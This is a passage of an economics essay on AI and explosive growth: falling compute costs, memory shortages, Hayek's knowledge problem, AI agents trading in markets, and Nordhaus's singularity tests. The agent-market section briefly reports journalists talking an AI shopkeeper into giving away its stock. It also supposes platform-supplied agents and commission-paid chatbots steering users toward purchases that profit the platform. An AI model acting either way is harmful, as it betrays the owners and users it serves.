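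AI developers have a particularly strong reason to be early. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a September article from Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 66 percent a quarter when a model has only just reached that score, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. At the initial rate, a developer that arrives six months late can charge only about an eighth as much.

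Developers are not waiting for cheaper chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A race between developers could explain these figures, but so could computing already earning more than its user cost, which would make buying now sensible even without rivals.

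Firms that use AI may also buy machines early to gain experience with it. That experience keeps its value better than the machines do, so a purchase that loses money by the user-cost formula can still be worthwhile.

### Substitution takes time

When electricity becomes expensive, a bakery can switch off some lights the same day. Replacing the ovens takes months, and moving to a better-insulated building takes years. Short-run elasticities of substitution are therefore lower than long-run ones, and an input can be a bottleneck for years even if producers can eventually do without it.

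A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Let the long-run elasticity between machines and other inputs be 2. At any moment firms use some mix of inputs and would prefer another, given current prices and time to rebuild, and they close this gap at a rate k of 20 percent a year. If the relative price of machines falls steadily, an economist who measures the elasticity over the first t years gets

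measured elasticity = 2 × [1 − (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt)]

| Years since the price began to fall | Measured elasticity | Spending on machines relative to other inputs, if their price falls 5% a year | If it falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 17 |

Machines and other inputs look like gross complements for eight years, although they are substitutes in the long run. Spending on machines relative to spending on other inputs falls at first and then recovers. In the fast case, this ratio drops by more than half before rising 17-fold, so extrapolating from the first few years would give even the wrong direction.

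The same eight years matter more in an economy that grows faster. At 2 percent growth, output rises by 17 percent in eight years. At 30 percent, it rises eightfold, and much of that growth has to happen while old buildings, contracts and habits still constrain firms. The gap between firms' actual and preferred mix of inputs also widens. If machine prices keep falling by 5 percent a year, firms use about 60 percent as many machines, relative to other inputs, as they would choose with time to adjust, but if prices fall by 40 percent a year, they use less than 1 percent as many.

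That last figure is too extreme to take literally. Firms would not close so large a gap at the same slow pace, because they would gain enormously by moving faster. They would pay for night shifts, prefabricated buildings and better planning. The model is still useful because it implies that whether fast growth keeps an economy in short-run bottlenecks depends on whether adjustment speeds up along with price changes.

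Estimates of the elasticity of substitution from ordinary times tend to be low. Bontadini and colleagues compare nine industries in twelve countries, using averages for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019 to reduce the influence of short-run adjustment. They estimate an elasticity of 0.54 between capital and labour, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. Their data predate generative AI, and they doubt that such estimates capture the full long-run response. A firm must redesign jobs, supplier relationships and incentives before AI becomes fully productive, and official statistics record little of this work as investment. They also suggest that AI could do some of the work of coordinating these changes, which would speed up adjustment.

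The same delay may explain why experiments with AI tools find gains that national data don't yet show. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that an AI system that can do an isolated task still needs costly integration into a firm's systems before it can handle a whole workflow. For example, a programmer who writes code 10 percent faster adds little if the code still waits as long for review. Nobody observes the cost of integration directly.

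### Changing a price is easier than changing a factory

If sellers changed their prices too slowly, buyers would respond to prices that were already out of date. Very high inflation offers some evidence on how fast sellers can change prices. Each price change costs the seller something, c, and an outdated price loses profit in proportion, a, to the square of the error. If the right price changes at a rate π and the seller updates it every T years, the cost per year is

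c/T + a × π² × T²/12

The T that minimises this cost is proportional to π^(−2/3). When the right price changes eight times as fast, the seller should update it four times as often. In *From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices* (2019), Fernando Alvarez and colleagues tested this on Argentine consumer prices from 1988 to 1997, when monthly inflation ranged from below zero to almost 200 percent. At high inflation, the frequency of price changes rose with roughly the two-thirds power of inflation, as the formula implies, but at low inflation it hardly varied with inflation.

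Inflation is an easier problem than a rapid change in relative prices, though. If all prices double every month, a café can quote its prices in a foreign currency and leave them alone. Switching currencies doesn't help a seller of computing whose costs fall by half relative to rent and wages, because the seller still has to find out what computing is now worth compared with everything else. Explosive growth could change relative prices enormously without any inflation.

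Updating prices still probably won't be the main obstacle. Suppose a seller updates a price once a year when its right level changes by 2 percent a year. If the right level instead fell 13-fold a year, the seller would update the price about every two weeks. Sellers can manage that, especially with software, but building a memory-chip factory in two weeks would be much harder.

### Falling prices for AI performance

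The AI build-out is the closest thing to a current test of investing when prices change quickly, because some of its prices are falling rapidly while others are rising rapidly. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. If a model's price fell at the average rate and its sales volume stayed constant, it would earn half of its lifetime revenue in a little over three months.

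*The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates of the price decline that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some performance levels. Bontadini and colleagues' 38.5 percent is only a 1.6-fold fall, partly because they follow the newest models, which often launch at high prices. They also divide each price by a capability index on which a mid-2024 model scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which treats GPT-5 as only 15 percent better. Prices fall fairly slowly for a firm that always wants the best model, and much faster for one that is content with last year's performance.

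In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objects that AI companies make large losses, so prices may be falling partly because investors subsidise users. Subsidies can explain only a little of the trend. If companies went from charging the full cost to charging a tenth of it, prices would fall tenfold once, which is less than one year's decline. Another commenter notes that the price of a finished piece of work also includes retries and paying someone to check the result. This is a stronger objection, since a firm that replaces a worker with AI has to pay for both.

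### Memory and a slow supply response

Some memory prices, by contrast, have risen more than tenfold since early 2025, according to Goldman Sachs estimates that Yang cites in *AI加剧美国通胀？*. Soto and colleagues note that the cost of leading AI processors per unit of computing has fallen steeply, but that the fast memory used with them has become a binding constraint. Two companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, produce roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

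Consumers now compete with data centres for chips. Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, find that American prices for video and information equipment rose by 12.2 percent in the year to July 2026, after falling by 6.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2019. They name AI demand, not tariffs, as the main cause, and calculate that the swing adds 0.4 percentage points to core inflation. Carollo and colleagues also find that price rises for data-centre inputs have been large enough to raise headline inflation. They count software among these inputs, though part of its price increase may reflect new AI features.

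HP's costs show how hard memory is to replace at short notice. Gao (2026) reports in *AI“科技通胀”全面外溢，科技通缩趋势正被打破？* that memory has gone from 15–18 percent of the cost of HP's components to about 35 percent, which means that HP's spending on memory relative to other parts has risen 2.5- to 3-fold. Microsoft said its memory and storage prices had risen more than 2.5-fold. If HP faced similar increases, it must be putting almost as much memory in each computer as before, so its short-run elasticity is close to zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, memory's share would have risen to only about 24 percent.

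Rising prices also reverse the usual advice to wait. If a $1,000 laptop loses a quarter of its value to wear each year and the interest rate is 5 percent, owning it for a year costs $365 when laptop prices fall by 6.5 percent, but only $178 when they rise by 12.2 percent. Buyers who expect further increases have a reason to buy now, and their purchases make the shortage worse.

A tenfold price increase should also attract new supply, but a factory that opens in three years will sell at the price then. If every memory maker builds, the price may fall before the new factories have paid for themselves. Gao quotes an investor who expects no substantial relief until between late 2028 and mid-2029, almost four years after the surge began. An economy growing 30 percent a year would reach more than two and a half times its original size during such a shortage.

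The supply of AI processors has responded faster, with the stock of Nvidia chips doubling about every ten months. But a shortage can persist if demand grows just as fast, and Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

### When prices don't do the rationing

A chip shortage can show up in rental prices even when purchase prices don't reflect it. Bontadini and colleagues explain that under competition, an owner who rents out equipment charges its user cost. A $30,000 chip with a user cost of 50 percent a year should therefore rent for about $1.71 an hour if it runs around the clock. If similar chips rent for $3 an hour, owning one yields over $11,000 a year more than its user cost. Buyers would then want more chips at $30,000 than the manufacturer could supply, and it would have to decide who gets them, perhaps by order date or by favouring large customers.

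A high rental price doesn't prove there is a shortage, however, because it may only reflect high interest rates. If the interest rate rises to 31 percent, the same chip has to rent for $2.60 to break even. The AI boom itself pushes interest rates up through data-centre investment, although the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that weaker housing investment has offset the effect so far.

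A queue does less damage if buyers can resell their place or what they bought. If a game studio gets the last chip at $30,000 and a hospital would pay $60,000 to use it, the studio can rent the chip to the hospital, so the chip still goes to the user who values it most. But the studio receives the profit from the shortage, so the manufacturer has less money and less incentive to expand.

Electricity is harder to reallocate in this way. Gao reports that Goldman Sachs expects American household electricity prices to rise by about 6 percent a year in 2026 and 2027. Yang reports the bank's estimates that data centres' demand for power adds about 0.08 percentage points to core inflation, and considerably more in some states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States.

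These increases are tiny compared with those for memory, but that doesn't mean power is easy to get. Regulators approve many household tariffs based on utilities' costs, so a shortage of capacity raises bills slowly. New power plants also have to wait for permission to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to the start of operation. A data centre's owner may be willing to pay several times the normal price for electricity, but a new plant can't start operating while its application is pending. Some data centre owners build their own generators instead, which is costly but lets them use chips that would otherwise lose value in storage.

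Governments also ration chips directly. Since 2022, American rules have required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese firm that would pay more than any other buyer may therefore get none, and the price that American buyers pay doesn't reflect its demand. The rules are meant to protect national security, which a market price would leave out, so the resulting allocation isn't necessarily a mistake. But an analyst who inferred the worldwide value of computing from American prices would underestimate it.

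## Market prices, central planning and AI agents that trade

An official who allocates chips by quota has to find out who would make the best use of them. In an open market, the buyers who expect to gain most can outbid the others without having to explain why. Hayek (1945) based his case against central planning on this difference in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Whether his case holds under explosive growth depends on how quickly people can act on prices and whether AI could plan better than anyone could in 1945.

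### Prices as news

Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived. Hayek's examples include a shipper who knows of half-empty steamers and anyone who knows of an idle machine. He argued that no central office could collect such knowledge in the form of statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality.

Suppose tin becomes scarce and its price rises. A cannery switches to glass jars, which makes glass more expensive, so a drinks company switches to cartons. Neither company needs to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

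Hayek also wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". As long as things go as expected, people can keep to their plans. Faster change should therefore make prices more useful, but it could also make them outdated before anyone acts on them.

If everybody knows that computing gets 40 percent cheaper every year, buyers can plan for it, so the change causes little trouble. Surprises are harder to plan for. Suppose they typically move the relative price of some input by 5 percent in a month and are as likely to raise it as lower it. Because surprises partly cancel out, the typical error grows with the square root of the delay.

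| Time between seeing a price and the decision taking effect | Typical error now | If surprises arrive ten times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9% | 3% |
| 1 month | 5% | 16% |
| 2 years | 24% | 77% |

Even in the last column, today's price is a good guide for choosing a supplier for tomorrow, but a poor one for deciding whether to build a factory that opens in two years, unless builders get faster too. If they worked ten times as fast, the error would return to 24 percent.

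A central planner would face the same surprises and would also lose time gathering reports. But a planner has an advantage in long-term decisions, because it could count all the factories being planned. Each maker of memory chips, for example, has to guess how many factories its rivals will build. Firms could learn some of this from futures markets, where people agree today on a price for later delivery, but most goods have no futures market for delivery several years ahead.

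### The socialist calculation debate

Hayek was joining an argument that Ludwig von Mises had begun in 1920. Mises claimed that without private ownership of machines and land there would be no market prices for them, so a planner couldn't tell how best to use them. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. State-owned firms would take those prices as given and produce until marginal cost equalled price. The board would raise a price when goods ran short and lower it when they piled up.

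In the bread market described earlier, the board could find a price between $5 and $6 by trial and error, without knowing any baker's costs. With modern software, a board could adjust millions of prices every minute, so slowness is no longer a strong objection to Lange's scheme. But bakers would still have little reason to look for a cheaper way to bake if they couldn't keep the savings.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make a newer case for centralisation in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI turns local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and lets the headquarters process much more of it.

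Their model compares shops that belong to their managers with shops that belong to a headquarters. A manager who owns her shop has more reason to put effort into it, because she could run it alone if negotiations with headquarters broke down. Central ownership makes it easier to coordinate the shops. If there are N similar shops and headquarters can process information about K of them, central ownership is sure to produce more when

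λ > (N/K) × [1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could produce without headquarters. With 100 shops and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can process ten shops needs a λ above 12. If AI lets it process all 100, a λ slightly above 1.2 is enough.

This result assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, the shops are useless to headquarters without their managers, and the model supports Hayek's conclusion that the managers should own the shops.

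Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent stores instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. The four largest retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

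These cases show that a headquarters can run a great many shops, but they are weaker evidence about an economy without markets. Mrs. Fields bought flour and hired staff at market prices, so it could work out whether giving away a cookie was worthwhile. Mises's objection was about an economy in which nobody has such prices.

Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Franchise companies keep much of their marketing and supply expertise at headquarters, so a café owner who could get that expertise from AI might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may work better during turbulence and innovation. Explosive growth would bring plenty of both, so their argument for centralization is weaker for the transition than for any calmer economy that might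 follow.

### Computing, collecting and revealing

A planner has to compute a good plan, collect the facts that go into it, and get people to reveal what only they know. AI helps a great deal with computing the plan and somewhat with collecting the facts, but very little with getting people to reveal private information.

If an economy has a million goods, each made from 100 others, checking that a plan has firms produce enough of everything takes about 100 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. If the plan also distinguishes 10,000 places and 365 delivery dates, the number rises to 365 trillion, which a data centre could still manage. Finding the best plan is much harder than checking one, and a richer economy would have more goods to plan for, but an AI boom would also supply more computing power.

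The plan is only as good as its figures for what each good takes to make. AI can extract many of these from invoices, sensors and recordings of experts at work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to perform worst in rare situations and with unusual tastes, where there is little data. Some of the knowledge the plan needs doesn't exist yet. Until tin becomes expensive, for example, a cannery may have no reason to try thinner tin and discover that it works just as well.

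Getting people to reveal what they know is also difficult because they may gain by lying. A hospital that wants chips will exaggerate its need if that gets it more of them. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem can prevent worthwhile trades even between one buyer and one seller. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each trader knows only their own figure. If both must take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them, the best possible rules let them trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. On average, they miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades and 16 percent of the possible gains.

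Faster computers don't change this result, because it comes from the traders' motives. It applies to markets as well as to planners, though it matters less in a market with many traders, where one person can hardly move the price by lying. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys trading rules from floor traders to AI agents and similarly concludes that impossibility results persist and only their cost changes.

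An AI planner could perhaps get around the problem by watching people so closely that they couldn't hide anything from it. Many people would refuse to live that way, and they might have their own AI to help them mislead the planner.

### Prices inside a perfect plan

Hayek argued that even a single planner with complete information would have to assign each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the whole plan.

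For example, a planner might have 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and give it to the most valuable uses first. The least valuable use that gets any is worth $60 per megawatt-hour. A proposed factory would use 2 megawatt-hours to make goods worth $100. The planner can reject it at once, because the same electricity is already producing benefits worth $120. Without the $60 figure, the planner would have to redo the whole plan for every proposal.

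Economists call the extra value from one more unit of a resource its shadow price. If V is the value of the best possible plan and E is the amount of electricity available, the shadow price of electricity is dV/dE. In a well-functioning market, the ordinary price would be about the same.

But nobody has to pay a shadow price. A planner might calculate that an hour of a clerk's work adds 50 cents of value, use that figure to decide where clerks should work, and still give every clerk a comfortable income. In a market, a clerk would earn about 50 cents an hour unless someone topped up the wage.

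### Agents that buy and sell

AI could help people take part in markets rather than plan the economy for them. An AI agent is a program that can act on somebody's behalf, for instance by comparing offers, haggling and paying. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because using markets involves transaction costs, which come from finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that others keep to them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, examines what would happen if agents drastically reduced these costs.

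Suppose a neighbour would pay $12 to borrow a drill, and lending it would cost the owner $5 in wear and worry. They could gain $7 between them, but arranging the loan takes $15 worth of their time, so it doesn't happen. If their AI agents can arrange it for 10 cents, the loan goes ahead. Agents could also pick better phone contracts than people do, or rank thousands of jobs so that an algorithm could match workers with employers.

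Shopping around takes time, and time becomes more valuable as people get richer. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that this may be why the internet didn't eliminate price differences between sellers, as many economists had expected. People in a fast-growing economy might therefore respond less to price differences than they do now, unless AI agents shop for them, in which case they might respond more.

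Making transactions easier also causes problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers get more applications than they can read. Sellers may make prices harder to compare, and an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer its user towards whatever earns the platform most. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises the problem that an agent's promise is hard to trust if its owner can shut the agent down and start another with no history. In response, the paper tests contracts that agents negotiate themselves.

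### Experiments with agent-run markets

In laboratory experiments, people trading in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers, usually reach the competitive price even though none of them knows it. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) attributes this to the way the auction clears, and proves that any prices and allocations it settles on form a competitive equilibrium for some distribution of wealth. This result is encouraging for AI traders because it doesn't depend on clever bidding. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) cautions that there is no prior reason to expect language-model agents to trade as people do.

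Most shopping is less structured than an auction. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants. Each customer wanted particular dishes and features, such as outdoor seating, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing to them. When the software gave each customer's agent the three best-matching restaurants, agents running GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

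Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered customers' total benefit by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave a restaurant 10 to 30 times as much advantage as better quality did. A restaurant in such a market has more reason to reply faster than to cut its prices. Market prices can't be a good guide if buyers stop looking after the first offer, though these figures are probably out of date because newer models are far more capable.

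In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents spent a week buying and selling on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that 69 people took part, each with a $100 budget, after telling Claude, Anthropic's model, what they wanted to buy and sell and how it should negotiate.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well agents knew the people they worked for. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their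 owners. Hayek's knowledge problem therefore remains even when each agent only has to learn one person's taste in books.

Anthropic also reran the trading with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. If that holds in larger markets, people who can afford the best agents will get better deals.

An economy also needs its agents to change prices when conditions change. *When a town of AI agents cannot coordinate* (Neely, 2026) describes a simulated town run by 100 agents. When tourist demand jumped, business revenue rose, but wages barely moved and very few menu prices changed. Software can change a price in a second, but only if it detects a reason to. This is a single simulation, but a sudden change that nobody had planned for is close to the case that matters most for Hayek's argument.

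People can also manipulate agents into mispricing things. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

### Signals that become easier to fake

In a March 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh calls AI an "informational shock" as well as a productivity shock. He argues that AI may weaken many of the signals economists have relied on, including credentials as evidence of skill, choices as evidence of what people want, and prices as evidence of scarcity.

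Essays and job applications reveal less about people when AI agents can write them. A good essay used to show that a student understood the subject, because it was hard to write one otherwise. If a tailored job application takes two hours, most applicants will be people who want the job and think they could get it. If an agent can write one in seconds, employers learn almost nothing from it. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to take effort. A $20 fee would discourage casual applicants, but also serious ones who are short of money.

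Somebody who discusses a purchase with a chatbot may end up wanting something they would not otherwise have considered. Leigh describes such preferences as "co-produced" by people and machines, and concludes that economists can no longer simply assume that people choose what makes them better off. The problem is worse if the chatbot's owner earns a commission on the sale.

Leigh says much less about how AI would weaken prices. Prices are harder to fake than essays, since a person who bids $50 may have to pay it. But a payment shows only what the buyer, or the buyer's agent, decided to do. If commissions steer a million shoppers towards one brand of shoes, the price of those shoes will rise and factories will make more of them, even if the shoppers would not otherwise have wanted them.

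### What prices leave out at any speed

Even prices that adjust instantly leave out harm to people outside the trade, like the smoke from the bakers' ovens. With powerful AI, that harm could include a catastrophe. Suppose a project would earn its developer $10 billion but has a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, a little less than a year of world output. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the project isn't worth doing. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion and the project looks very profitable to the developer.

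Making the developer liable for all the damage would not fix this, because neither the developer nor any insurer could pay. A government could charge for the expected damage in advance, but it would have to estimate the probability of the damage without a market price to go by.

Growth makes this omission more serious. People who are ten times as rich get less from an extra dollar, so they would give up far more money to avoid the same risk of dying. Meanwhile, developers racing each other lose more from every month they spend on caution.

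Market power can also distort prices while they are falling. Suppose one company controls the supply of computing, and customers buy about 2 percent more whenever the price falls by 1 percent. The company's most profitable price is then twice its marginal cost. If its costs halve every year, its price halves too, and customers see rapid progress. But they still pay twice the competitive price and buy a quarter as much computing as they would at that price. Growth will also be slower where firms use computing to design and make more computing.

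Shahidi and colleagues see control over computing, data and distribution as a central concern for regulators. A company that owned most of the world's computing would in effect be a private central planner. It would decide internally which projects got computing, and outsiders would not see the shadow prices behind its decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that such concentrated economic power can turn into political power.

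Prices also don't reflect the wants of people who have no money, and if labour's share of income falls far enough, those people could include many who now live on wages. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that AI agents trading faster than people can oversee them may worsen inequality. It considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly, but an auction favours whoever starts with the most money, however well the agents bid.

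Suppose a field can feed 100 people, who can pay a total of $1,000 a month for its crops, and the owner of a data centre offers $5,000 a month for the land. The data centre gets the field, even if the people then go hungry. A planner could overrule the market and reserve the field for food. A government could instead give each person another $50 a month, which would let them outbid the data centre and decide for themselves what to grow there.

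## Testing for an approaching singularity with prices and income shares

If machines were starting to outbid people across a whole economy, national statistics on prices and incomes should eventually show it. Nordhaus built a set of tests on this idea. In his model, information capital has to take a growing share of costs before it can speed up the economy, so economists can look for that shift before growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity.

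### What the model predicts along the way

The next table shows results from Nordhaus's model with the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1.25, technology improving by 10 percent a year, a constant labour force, and machines losing 5 percent a year to wear. The run starts when information capital earns 10 percent of all income. The last column shows the forecast an analyst would get by extending the current rise in a straight line.

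| Information capital's share of income | Growth of output per year | Rise in the share per year | Years until the share reaches 80% | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.2 points | 119 | 350 |
| 20% | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 83 | 159 |
| 40% | 5.8% | 0.7 points | 45 | 57 |
| 60% | 11.7% | 0.9 points | 20 | 21 |

By the time the share reaches 80 percent, output is growing by about 25 percent a year. In the early decades, changes in the share are easier to detect than changes in growth. A doubling of the share from 10 to 20 percent would stand out in the statistics, whereas a rise in growth from 1.1 to 2.4 percent could just be a good decade. But the share never rises by much more than a point a year, so a sudden break in it should not be expected. Straight-line forecasts made early on also put its later rise far too late.

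### Nordhaus's seven tests

In 2015, Nordhaus applied one test to consumers' spending and six to production, using American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014.

| What he measured | What should happen before a singularity | What had happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods that get relatively cheaper | Rises | Fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949, with no pickup | Negative |
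| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100% | Rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell 0.2% a year after 2000 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises toward 100% | About 5% in 1960, 9% in 1990 and 10% in 2012 | Positive, over 100 years away |
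| Wage growth | Speeds up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

For the spending test, Nordhaus took up to 90 categories of consumption, with data going back to 1929, and compared the change in spending on each with the change in its relative price. If σ were 1, the two would be unrelated. With all periods pooled, the coefficient was 0.19, so when a good's relative price fell by 10 percent, spending on it fell by about 2 percent. That corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.8, which means people were substituting only weakly. The coefficient varied widely between periods, from 0.90 in 1948–1969 to −0.17 in 1990–2013. The last figure would put σ above 1, but it is too imprecise to rule out a σ of exactly 1.

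In a group of well-measured industries that make up about a third of GDP, shifts in spending reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.015 points if petrol is excluded.

An average over many categories could also miss a single decisive sector. Nordhaus conceded in his 2017 revision that one sector with rapidly falling prices would be enough if it took over consumers' budgets. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by 21 percent a year while its share of spending rose by 4.7 percent a year, which implies an elasticity of about 1.2. Internet access shows how easily this kind of inference goes wrong. Its relative price fell by 5 percent a year and its share rose by 25 percent a year, so the same calculation gives an elasticity above 5. Its share much more likely rose because households were getting connected for the first time.

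### The two positive results

Nordhaus extended the rise in capital's share of income in a straight line and found that it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He called this exercise primitive. Another problem is that it defines capital more broadly than his model does. In the model, "capital" means information capital, and buildings and all other inputs count as labour. The test counts all income that doesn't go to workers as capital income, including rents on houses, royalties on minerals and the earnings of self-employed people.

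Capital's share also rose too fast for his mechanism to explain. Suppose output per worker grew by about 1.5 percent a year after 2000. Since capital fell slightly relative to output, capital per worker, as adjusted for quality by the statisticians, must have grown by about 1.3 percent a year. With σ at 1.25, that growth would have raised capital's share by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The share actually rose by almost 0.5 points a year, so something else must account for most of the rise.

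Information capital's share of the capital stock comes closer to what the model describes. But Nordhaus compared it with the same 80 percent threshold, which refers to a share of income. Computers and software lose value quickly, so they have to earn more per dollar of their price than buildings do. If information capital makes up a tenth of the capital stock by value, and costs its owners 30 percent of its value each year while other capital costs 10 percent, it earns a quarter of all capital income. If capital earns 40 percent of total income, information capital earns 10 percent of the total.

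The run in the first table starts there, with 119 years to go. Nordhaus's answer of more than a century therefore still holds after this correction if σ is 1.25 and technology improves by 10 percent a year. If technology improved by 40 percent a year and machines wore out by 20 percent a year, growth would be four times as fast at every stage and each wait would be a quarter as long.

### What the later versions changed

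In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus dropped wages and capital-goods prices from the score. He kept the spending test but stopped counting it as a test for a singularity, because consumers' choices alone cannot make growth rise without limit. He added two tests, one of σ and one of whether fast growth might be going unmeasured because of bad statistics. Of the six tests in the new score, two were weakly positive, one was ambiguous and three were negative.

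The evidence was ambiguous for σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which matters most in the model. Estimates in the earlier studies that Nordhaus reviewed ranged from 0.7 to 1.25. His own estimates for American business since 1948 ranged from 0.48 to 1.27, depending on the period and the method. For the whole period, he got 1.08 when he assumed that technology had favoured neither input, and 0.66 when he allowed for a steady drift in technology. If technology has been drifting in capital's favour, the drift explains part of the rise in capital's share, and substitution explains less of it. Data on shares and quantities alone can't show which account is right.

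He also estimated how easily information capital replaces other capital. For information-processing equipment, the elasticity was 1.57 over 1929–2015 but only 0.71 after 2000. For software, research and other intellectual property, it was 3.46 over the whole period and 1.28 after 2000. But these figures provide little information about workers, because a firm that replaces its filing cabinets with a computer raises the measured elasticity even if it keeps every clerk.

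Nordhaus tested for hidden growth by looking for unexplained productivity gains in industries that use computers, such as an airline's gains from better booking software. In his industry data for 1987–2014, productivity in computers and electronics grew by almost 8 percent a year, but he found no general acceleration elsewhere.

In his 2021 article, Nordhaus called his conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative" and offered the tests as early warning signs.

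### Stanford's monthly tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates a set of indicators every month in its Transformation Tracker. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of capital. It dropped σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity growth because, by definition, the standard accounts don't contain it. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it thinks the ratio could move either way and would probably fall eventually.

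The run in the first table supports that last decision. As information capital's share goes from 40 to 80 percent, effective capital rises 32-fold relative to output. Yet the number of machines per unit of output falls by almost two thirds, because each machine improves by 10 percent a year. Growth in the ratio of effective capital to output also slows, from 10 percent a year at the start of the run to 6 percent by the time the share reaches 80 percent, whereas Nordhaus expected it to speed up. The falling ratio in the American data was therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than his score implied.

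The lab added several indicators, including interest rates and energy use. The most original is the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of spending on a product that goes to capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose $30 of a device's $100 price goes to its maker's workers, $30 to the maker's capital and $40 to a parts supplier, which in turn pays $10 to workers and $30 to capital. Capital's share is then 60 percent. At 100 percent, machines would be making the product and all its parts without human labour, which in electronics would be close to machines reproducing themselves.

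To judge each indicator, the lab's researchers proceed as follows:

1. They fit a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of good and bad years to cluster.
2. They simulate thousands of paths the indicator might have taken after 2019 if its trend had stopped in 2010, with extra spread because their estimate of the trend is uncertain.
3. They compare the latest one-year average with those simulated paths. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

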